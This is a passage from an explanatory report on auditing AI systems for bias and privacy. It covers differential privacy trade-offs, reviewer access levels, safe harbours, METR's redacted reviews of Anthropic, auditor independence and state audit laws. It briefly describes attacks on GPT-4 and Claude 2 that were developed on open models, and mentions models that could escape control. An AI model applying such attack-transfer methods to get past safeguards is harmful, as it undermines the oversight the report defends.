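The ban on access by other parties is harder to reconcile with outside review. It appears to stop an employer from using this permission to give an auditor the individual records that auditors use in New York. The article doesn't specify whether a contractor who follows the company's instructions counts as another party. An auditor could still receive totals, although small groups create problems with these. The deletion rule also makes it harder to check later whether a model update has brought the bias back.

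The article does not require developers to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. Developers of hiring tools will have to do so from December 2027. Until then, a company that does not want to find out whether its system is biased can cite the strict conditions as a reason not to test it.

### Why differential privacy can cost small groups more

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a model, can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. In the standard training method, the developer calculates a gradient for each example, which is the change to the weights that would most improve the model's answer. The developer then clips, or shortens, any gradient above a set length and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

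A model tends to do worse at first on kinds of examples it seldom sees, so these examples have longer gradients, and clipping shrinks those gradients more. If the limit is 1, clipping reduces a gradient of length 3 to a third of its length and one of length 12 to a twelfth. Rare examples are also too few to outweigh the noise.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for rare classes than for common ones. They cut the number of training images of the handwritten digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary model still recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, which were common. With differential privacy, which combined gradient clipping and noise, at an ε of about 6, the model recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s. With clipping alone, it recognised 93% of 8s, so most of the drop occurred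 only when clipping and noise were combined.

They also trained models to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African American English. The private models lost much more accuracy on the African American English tweets. The task was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had marked about 90% of the tweets with an emoji that indicated the answer.

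Differential privacy can reduce a model's accuracy more for small groups than for large ones, but it doesn't always. In one test from *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), it lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on common classes and by 68 on a rare one. On two other datasets, one of them with fewer women than men, the minority did not consistently lose more accuracy. The loss depends on the complexity of each group's data as well as the group's size.

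Results for language models are also mixed. In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to detect hate speech. On one dataset, the model caught 62% of hateful comments without differential privacy but only 37% at an ε of 0.5. The gaps in error rates between groups shrank, mainly because the model missed more hate speech about most groups, so a reviewer who looked only at the gaps would have recorded an improvement. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) found that private fine-tuning increased gender bias.

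*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) found less bias on some tests in VaultGemma, which Google trained with differential privacy from the start. In sentences about men's and women's jobs, VaultGemma preferred the stereotyped version 50.3% of the time, close to the neutral 50%, compared with 58.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 3. VaultGemma was not consistently less biased when completing text, and all the models did so badly on BBQ, a question-answering test, that their bias scores meant little. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that differential privacy weakens stereotypes the model would otherwise memorise. But differential privacy limits learning from any single example, and common stereotypes appear in a great many, so VaultGemma may instead have learned less about everything.

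A model that learns less because of differential privacy can also make more false claims. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and asked it to write about topics from them. On AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy and 31.6% at an ε of 8. A fact had to recur several times in the training data before a model trained with differential privacy learned it, and the models made up facts instead of leaving gaps. The study did not compare demographic groups, but facts about a small community probably recur less often than facts about a large one.

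Developers have alternatives to the standard method of private training. Islam and colleagues cite a study in which one of them, PATE, harmed underrepresented groups less. *Privacy Regularization* (2021) describes two methods that gave comparable protection in its tests without harming underrepresented authors more than others, but they lack differential privacy's mathematical guarantee. Abandoning privacy protection would also hurt underrepresented groups, because attacks on models trained without it expose them more, according to evidence cited by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov.

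### What filters remove

Developers often filter training text to remove offensive material and personal details, which is one reason African American English is scarce in major training datasets. Filtering with a list of banned words removes friendly uses of a word along with insults, and pages about sexual health along with pornography.

Filters that learn from labelled examples can make similar mistakes. In one test set that Islam and colleagues used, 32% of the comments mentioning Black people were labelled "toxic", compared with 8% of all comments. A filter that learns from such data may delete harmless pages just because they mention Black people.

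The total amount of deleted text can hide how much a filter removes from a less common dialect. If a filter deletes 5% of pages in standard English and 30% of pages in a dialect that makes up 0.1% of the dataset, the overall loss is still about 5%.

Privacy filters can have the same effect. A rule that deletes every page mentioning someone's illness or sexual orientation would remove many pages where disabled or gay people describe their own lives. Replacing names with invented ones preserves more of this writing, but other details may still identify the author. Before deleting anything, a developer should measure how much each filter would remove from different dialects and topics. To do this, the developer needs to label a sample of texts by dialect and topic but doesn't need to record the authors' ethnicity.

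### Ways around the missing data

Reviewers have several ways to estimate unequal treatment without a complete record of everyone's group.

| Method | Who learns a real person's group? | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-description | The company or auditor | People who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Inference from names | Nobody for certain, but the company records a guess | Wrong guesses distort the gap |
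| Synthetic users | Nobody, if the users are entirely invented | Real users may behave differently |
| Trusted intermediary | The intermediary, at least briefly | Too few people may take part |
| Aggregate analysis of conversations | The model that reads them, if they reveal it | The model may misread them, and small groups may disappear from the results |

People's own descriptions of themselves are usually the most accurate data for each person who answers, but those who answer may not represent the group. Suppose 100 members of a minority apply for a job and the tool selects 40. If 30 of those selected and 20 of those rejected state their ethnicity, the selection rate appears to be 60% instead of 40%. Asking after the decision reassures people that the employer can't use the answer against them, but it makes this error more likely.

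He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about sharing sensitive data for bias checks. When asked directly, participants put the most weight on what information a project would collect and how the project would protect it. When they chose between realistic scenarios, the project's purpose and the payment mattered more. They trusted research centres more than commercial companies, and were unexpectedly more willing to share when a project asked for more data. The choices were hypothetical, so real participation could be lower.

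Names are easier to obtain. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) cites a method from the US consumer finance regulator that uses public information to estimate race and ethnicity. But even a fairly accurate method works badly for a small group. Suppose it recognises 80% of the 20 minority members in a sample of 1,000 and wrongly labels 5% of the others. Of the 65 people it labels as members, 49 would not be. If the model selects 30% of the minority and 50% of everyone else, the true gap is 20 percentage points, but the reviewer would see a gap of about 5. The company would also have created a sensitive and often false record about people who never agreed to it. New York doesn't accept such guesses in its audits.

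Synthetic users can be invented people, as in a paired test, or artificial records that software generates to resemble a real dataset. Artificial records preserve more of the patterns in the real data, but Zaccour and colleagues warn that generating them can remove outliers, who are more likely to belong to minorities.

A trusted intermediary can collect people's answers and keep them from the company. In the system that He and colleagues describe, the intermediary splits each answer using a random number. If the code for someone's ethnicity is 7 and the random number is 50, the intermediary keeps 57 (7 + 50) and the company gets −43 (7 − 50). Neither number alone reveals the answer, but their average is 7. Software can calculate selection rates from the split numbers without showing either side the original codes. A women's workforce council in Boston uses this general technique to measure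 pay gaps.

This avoids the errors that noise would add, but it doesn't make a small sample larger. The intermediary also handles the original answer before splitting it, so participants must trust the intermediary to delete both the answer and the random number. The final result can still reveal what happened to someone who is the only member of a group.

In aggregate analysis, a model reads conversations and reports only general patterns to the developer's staff. OpenAI used this method in its study of users' first names. The method can cover far more conversations than people could read, but a model that misunderstands a dialect will also misreport how well a chatbot served people who speak it. If the developer protects privacy by hiding any pattern found among fewer than 50 users, it will never see a problem that affects only 20. Users may also object to the analysis even if no person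 reads their messages.

### Where the two kinds of reviewer disagree

Bias and privacy reviewers can undo each other's work. A privacy team may delete the only data that could reveal discrimination, while a bias team may build a database of sensitive information that attackers would want to steal. The two teams should agree on the questions before collecting any data, test with invented people where possible, and collect real people's data only for questions that invented people can't answer. After any change to a filter or to ε, the bias team should repeat its tests on small groups. The privacy team should check whether outsiders could identify anyone from the bias team's published results.

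Bias and privacy reviewers will disagree about how long to keep sensitive data and how precisely to report on small groups. A bias reviewer wants to compare this year's results with last year's, while a privacy reviewer would prefer that the company had deleted last year's records. Tests can measure how much accuracy a model loses for speakers of a dialect under a stricter privacy guarantee, but not whether the extra protection is worth it. Those speakers should have a say in the decision because they would bear both the loss of accuracy and the risk of exposure, though many of them may disagree with one another.

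## How much access does an outside reviewer need?

How much access a reviewer needs depends on the question. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot gives two invented users different advice, but calculating an extraction rate requires the training data. Developers have reasons to keep their records from outside reviewers, including privacy law and concerns about trade secrets and theft.

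### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access. With black-box access, a reviewer can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it calculates while processing text), and lets the reviewer retrain it. Outside-the-box access gives the reviewer information about how the developer built and uses the model.

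The table separates black-box access through a chatbot's website from access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly to a model, because an API allows larger and better controlled tests.

| Access | Bias questions a reviewer can answer | Privacy questions a reviewer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Does this product treat two invented people differently? | Does it reveal a particular person's phone number, or infer where a user lives? |
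| API (black-box) | How large is the gap over thousands of paired requests, and does it change with the instructions? | How often does a leak occur in repeated attempts? |
| Word probabilities (grey-box) | Does the model find a stereotyped sentence more likely than its opposite? | Does the model show signs of having seen a given record? |
| Weights and activations (white-box) | Does the model register an applicant's race after someone has removed the name? | Does retraining bring back personal text that the model had stopped revealing? |
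| Training data, documents and staff (outside-the-box) | Which data or rating instructions could have caused a gap? | What share of the personal details in the data can an attacker extract, and who reads users' chats? |

A reviewer can have one kind of access without the others. Someone who downloads an open model has its weights but may know almost nothing about its training data. Even a reviewer with complete access to a developer can't see how many applicants an employer rejected, because the employer holds those records.

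Tests of a finished product can also be hard to interpret. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that an outsider often can't tell whether a filter blocked a request, the model declined to answer or the website cut the answer off. Researchers also need access to a fixed version, since a company may change its model during a study.

### Are black-box tests enough?

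Casper and colleagues argue that reviewers need more than the ability to send a model requests and read its answers. A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and their tests can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out. With white-box access to the model's internals, software can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

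Black-box testers also can't examine a product's parts separately. Suppose a model gives out a private phone number once in every 1,000 attempts, and a filter blocks 99% of those answers. A black-box tester would see the number once in every 100,000 attempts, and would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of finding the leak. A reviewer who could turn off the filter would need about 2,300.

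Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. A developer that knows the test can correct the model's answers on those cases without fixing the cause of the bias. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, since hiring models have given neutral-sounding reasons for unequal decisions.

White-box access can help an auditor test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model answers differently after a user mentions being conservative or liberal. If software can't determine from the model's activations which of the two the user mentioned, that is stronger evidence of equal treatment than any number of similar-looking answers.

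Reading activations would be less useful in a hiring audit. Models can usually identify an invented applicant's race from the name, so the auditor would almost certainly find race in the activations. That wouldn't prove that race affected the decision, and a paired test would still give more direct evidence. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading activations are imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access shows how the actual system behaves, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient, which is compatible with calling it the minimum. Google went further while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, saying that there would "always be better methods" of checking performance than access to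 source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

The case for deeper access is strongest for privacy, where leaks may be rare and a reviewer needs the training data to know what to look for. Black-box tests are often enough to show that a product treats groups differently, provided that the reviewer can use the product's real instructions. Finding out why usually requires deeper access. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers can't otherwise judge what it means when an audit finds no problems.

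### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit of a leading developer should give. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, word probabilities, some internal information | Differences between written policies and actual practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
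| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, staff interviews, part of the training data | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, training data, authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

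In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for advanced models. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

The proposal covers four kinds of safety and security risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. This includes theft of users' data but not discrimination, so an auditor could give a company a good report at any of these levels without testing whether its models treat groups equally.

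Some of the reasoning still applies to bias. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", where an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company's work and readers mistake that for a judgement of the whole. For example, a developer could have its best-known model audited for bias while most hiring firms buy a smaller, cheaper one. An AAL-2 auditor would confirm that the tested model is the one in use, and would repeat some of the company's own tests to check whether the company had reported only flattering results.

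Even well-qualified reviewers can't always check the final version of a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could not properly check whether the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective. That review was about safety, but a bias tester who saw only an earlier version would have the same problem.

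### What stops outsiders from testing

A company's terms of service can prohibit the tests a reviewer wants to run. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven companies' policies in early 2024 and found that they prohibited studying most of the flaws researchers were interested in. The terms commonly banned users from bypassing safeguards or generating hate speech, which a bias tester may need to do.

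Companies can enforce these terms by closing accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among researchers who did their research despite the rules, so it can't show how common suspensions were or how many people the rules deterred.

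Researchers also risk being sued. Two US laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, let companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or get around technical protections. OpenAI tried to have part of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper had hacked its model. Researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to study bias in generative AI, but in October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend one.

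Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues say these favour people with connections to the company and often leave unsuccessful applicants without an answer. A company can also use its programme to turn away critics.

Conversation logs contain personal data about users and the people they mention, so each additional reader adds to the privacy risk. The EU's conditions for using sensitive data to correct bias may also give a developer legal grounds to refuse an auditor's request.

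### Safe harbours and flaw disclosure

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. Both would cover testing for ordinary security faults and for any system behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, including biased output.

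One objection to protecting outside researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions is that attackers would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer this well for lawsuits by making protection depend on what people did, which those people would have to justify afterwards. Account suspensions are harder because a company has to decide whether to block someone while the person is still sending suspicious requests. For these cases, Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has done something similar for research on Meta's social media data.

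A company's promise also can't protect a researcher from criminal charges, and it means little if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves in early 2024.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across someone's personal data, they would have to stop testing, report it and delete their copies. Stopping is sensible for an ordinary security fault, but a privacy tester who stopped at the first leaked phone number could not measure an extraction rate, so privacy research would need a more specific rule.

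In 2025, Longpre and other researchers also proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, with standard report forms and a central body to pass reports to every affected company. This would suit language models well, because one model's bias against a dialect can appear in many firms' products, and the person who finds it may not know whom to tell.

Adoption of safe harbours has been limited. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope remained unclear. Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours to policymakers and developers in January 2026.

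### Secure access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving reviewers deeper access. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues say at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Attackers also target reviewers. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but described both incidents as near misses.

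Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk. Reviewers can work in a secure room at the company, as international nuclear inspectors do at the sites they visit. They can also use an interface that runs white-box tests without letting them copy the weights. Even then, some combinations of internal values would allow someone to reconstruct part of the model. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

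In another method, reviewers write their tests using mock data, and the company then runs those tests on the real records. This could suit bias audits of users' conversations, because reviewers would need to see only the totals. They would still have to trust the company to use the right records.

A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, can hide the model from the reviewer and the test from the company. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

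Anthropic went further in October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting on-site access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. METR's published reviews of Anthropic cover risks from the models' own behaviour and from faster AI research, so they don't fill the gap in outside testing for bias and privacy.

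Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has given researchers approved by a national regulator a legal right to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure, and their research must concern risks to society, including discrimination and threats to privacy. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. These rules cover a chatbot only if it is part of a service that the European Commission has designated as very large, and they don't give researchers a general right to a model's weights or training data.

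### Access without the right to publish

A reviewer can see a great deal and still be unable to tell the public about it. METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how the right to see information can be separate from the right to publish it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a later arrangement gave METR far more access and removed the veto. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information.

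METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but in November Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR had seen test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and had questioned researchers. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

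The arrangement still gave METR some protection. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could also disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

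Anthropic said that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is serious because publishing an efficient training method could speed up the research that worried METR. Large redactions can be avoided, however. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where the report said so.

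Protecting trade secrets would rarely justify hiding the results of a bias audit, because a competitor could learn almost nothing about how to train a model from a table of selection rates by race. Privacy findings need more care, because a working extraction attack could expose real people's personal information. But a reviewer can usually publish how often the attack succeeds and withhold the method until the developer has fixed the leak.

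Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement, particularly while methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI remain unsettled. Methods for testing bias are better established, so other researchers could check a published result by repeating the test. Before a bias or privacy review begins, the contract should state who can redact the findings and for what reasons, and should let the reviewer disclose any redaction that affects a conclusion.

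## What makes an outside reviewer independent?

A reviewer with a contractual right to publish can still depend on the company. If a developer chooses the reviewer, pays it and later decides whether to rehire it, the reviewer has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be. American lawmakers and the White House produced several sets of rules and promises about outside AI reviewers in 2026, but the most detailed of them still let the developer choose and pay the reviewer.

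### How a company can influence its reviewer

Suppose the firm that sells the CV-ranking tool talks to two auditors. One wants to submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break. The other offers to calculate impact ratios from existing records, which is cheaper. The firm can hire the cheaper auditor, who will do honest work but won't find out why fewer women get interviews.

Payment also puts pressure on reviewers. A fee that depends on a good result is a conflict of interest, but a flat fee doesn't remove the pressure. An audit firm that earns 40% of its income from one developer risks far more by displeasing that developer than a firm that earns 2%. Unpaid reviewers may also hold back criticism if they need the developer's permission to keep testing its models.

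A company that sets the scope of a review can keep the reviewer away from its worst problems. For example, it could commission a test for gender bias in English and leave out race, dialect and every other language. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system.

The right to publish matters most when the findings are bad. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a law under which evaluators would publish their own review of a developer's risk report and state where they disagreed with it. They would have to protect confidential information, but the developer generally couldn't restrict anything else they wrote, including complaints about its conduct during the review. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of one of the bills discussed below,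 reproduces these terms. Anthropic wrote them for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but they would suit a bias audit just as well.

Reviewers who also sell advice to the company they review have more to lose by criticizing it. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other services. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition's article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* uses Andersen's own collapse to argue that auditors have a strong reason to protect their reputations, but that reason didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. The incentive is probably weaker for bias auditors, because investors notice when a company goes bankrupt, but rejected job applicants seldom find out that a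 tool treated them unfairly.

New York's ban on auditors with a stake in the hiring tool only partly ensures independence, because the employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from environmental regulation in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private firm that the plant chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

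Their sample contained 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system, which changed four things:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which the researchers called backchecks.
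- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. The researchers had independent staff measure pollution at the plants so they could check the accuracy of the auditors' reports under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

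Random assignment of the plants makes this strong evidence that the new system worked in Gujarat. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. A rule that only moved auditors' fees into a common pool might achieve much less, because nobody would be checking the auditors' work.

The trial's methods apply best to bias audits of hiring tools. Many employers use such tools, so a regulator could assign auditors at random, as Gujarat did with its plants. A second auditor could recalculate an impact ratio from the same records or repeat a paired test, much as the technical staff repeated a pollution reading. A regulator could also check whether impact ratios cluster just above 0.8, as the pollution readings clustered just below the legal limit.

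The Gujarat scheme carries over less well to audits of the leading AI developers. There are few such developers, and few reviewers with the skill and security to examine their models, so random assignment would often mean choosing between two or three candidates. Pollution inspectors can take a sample from a chimney, whereas a reviewer who wants to measure memorisation needs the developer to hand over training data. Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding it. New York sets no pass mark for bias, and the European data protection authorities set no number for an "insignificant" chance of extracting personal data. Backchecks can catch an auditor's measurement errors, but they can't settle how much bias or leakage is acceptable.

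### California's auditor registry

On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws about AI auditors. One creates a registry and the other creates a way to recognise especially qualified auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

California's registry law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2029 to set up a public register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must disclose which California laws they audit under, what standards they use, and why they consider their methods reliable.

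The independence rules are more detailed than New York's. Registered auditors may not:

- have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence
- evaluate a system or process that they materially designed, built or operated for the client
- assign someone to the audit who had a material role in the same subject matter at the client during the previous 12 months
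- let individual auditors seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit

The law doesn't treat reasonable payment from the client as a conflict of interest. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them take one as soon as their part in the audit ends. An auditor may also sell the client other services, provided those services don't compromise the auditor's objectivity and the auditor doesn't later audit its own work.

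The auditor must give the client a written report that lists each deficiency and, where appropriate, how to correct it. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including any important gaps in access. This would help a reader judge a report that found no deficiencies, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, so only the client is sure to see it.

The agency can investigate complaints against auditors, remove them from the register and refer cases to the attorney general. It must first give them a chance to contest the removal or correct the problem. Licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules on independence instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The law also protects employees who report their audit firm's violations. These employees may be the only people who know that a manager softened a finding.

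### Do "covered AI audits" include bias and privacy?

The registry could apply to people who check for discrimination or privacy problems. The law defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. The definition doesn't name specific state laws, so it doesn't exclude California's discrimination and privacy laws.

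An audit of privacy controls seems to fit the definition. California requires certain businesses to assess privacy risks before they use personal information to train automated decision technology. If a developer hires an outside firm to check whether its assessment procedures comply, the firm is examining controls that state law requires.

The people who conduct California's yearly cybersecurity audits probably won't have to register. The registry law doesn't affect audits required under other rules that were already in operation when it took effect, and the cybersecurity rules have been in force since January 2026.

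Bias audits are harder to bring under the law. California's employment rules require employers to keep records but not to test their tools, so an audit of their record-keeping would probably be covered. A paired test, however, measures how a model treats applicants rather than checking an internal control. Someone could argue that the law also covers an audit of an employer's testing procedure, because the employer can't reliably avoid discrimination without one. Even then, the law would apply to an auditor who checks that the employer ran a test, but perhaps not to one who runs the test.

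The history of the companion bill supports the narrower reading. The California Assembly Committee's July analysis describes a version that covered any audit to verify "whether the AI system or model complies with applicable state law". That wording would easily have covered a test for unlawful discrimination, but lawmakers later replaced it with the wording about internal controls. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the result as a system for evaluating models' compliance with state law, which is broader than the final text.

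However, the final registry law also applies to voluntary audits. The 2025 version set standards for audits carried out under state statutes, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). As the California Assembly Committee noted in July 2026, the state had not yet enacted any independent AI audit requirement, so a registry limited to compulsory audits would have covered few audits.

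The narrow definition helps academics and journalists, who can probably keep testing models' answers without registering or paying a fee. But it could also let a company sell superficial "bias audits" in California without following the new independence rules. The agency could clarify this in regulations before 2029.

### California's verification organisations

The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates the status of independent verification organisation (IVO) for AI auditors that the Government Operations Agency has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must publish its criteria and application requirements by January 1, 2028.

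An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. It should have no "operational or management dependence" on that company and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The agency will have procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that has a conflict of interest, misrepresents its work or fails to follow appropriate standards.

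These rules prevent a developer from openly buying a good result, but not from choosing the most lenient IVO, setting a narrow scope or switching to another IVO after a bad report. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, but it doesn't have to report what it found at each company.

The law refers to "the risks posed by an AI system or model" without listing them, so the agency could include discrimination and privacy. An early version listed risks including cyberattacks, chemical and nuclear threats, manipulation, and models that act on their own or escape control, but it left out bias. Lawmakers removed the list. The committee's analysis of the later bill gives biased software, including a Twitter tool that favoured white faces when it cropped photographs, as an example of why audits are useful.

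Lawmakers also removed a legal benefit for developers. Under the early version, if a recognised body had certified a model, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This makes a lenient audit less valuable to developers, but it may also make them less willing to pay for any audit.

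### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first US state law to require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent third-party audits. The audits must take place every year, and the Transparency Coalition reports that the law also has rules on auditors' access, how long results must be kept, and publication. This addresses two weaknesses of California's approach, since developers can't avoid an audit and the results don't automatically stay with them.

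The law's main purpose is to prevent catastrophes. Developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their systems and govern themselves internally. An auditor could find that a developer had fully followed its framework without testing whether the developer's model treats Black and White job applicants equally. Some of the security checks could help protect users' data, but privacy isn't their main purpose.

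Virginia has not yet set any rules for auditors. Under HB 797, a legislative commission is to study the subject and recommend a licensing system for verification organisations, under an existing state agency or a new one. The Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a bill in early 2027. Lawmakers could require a licensed organisation to have expertise in discrimination or privacy law, but HB 797 leaves the scope of verification and the definition of independence to be decided later.

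### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy advanced models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
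2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company corrects any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the response.

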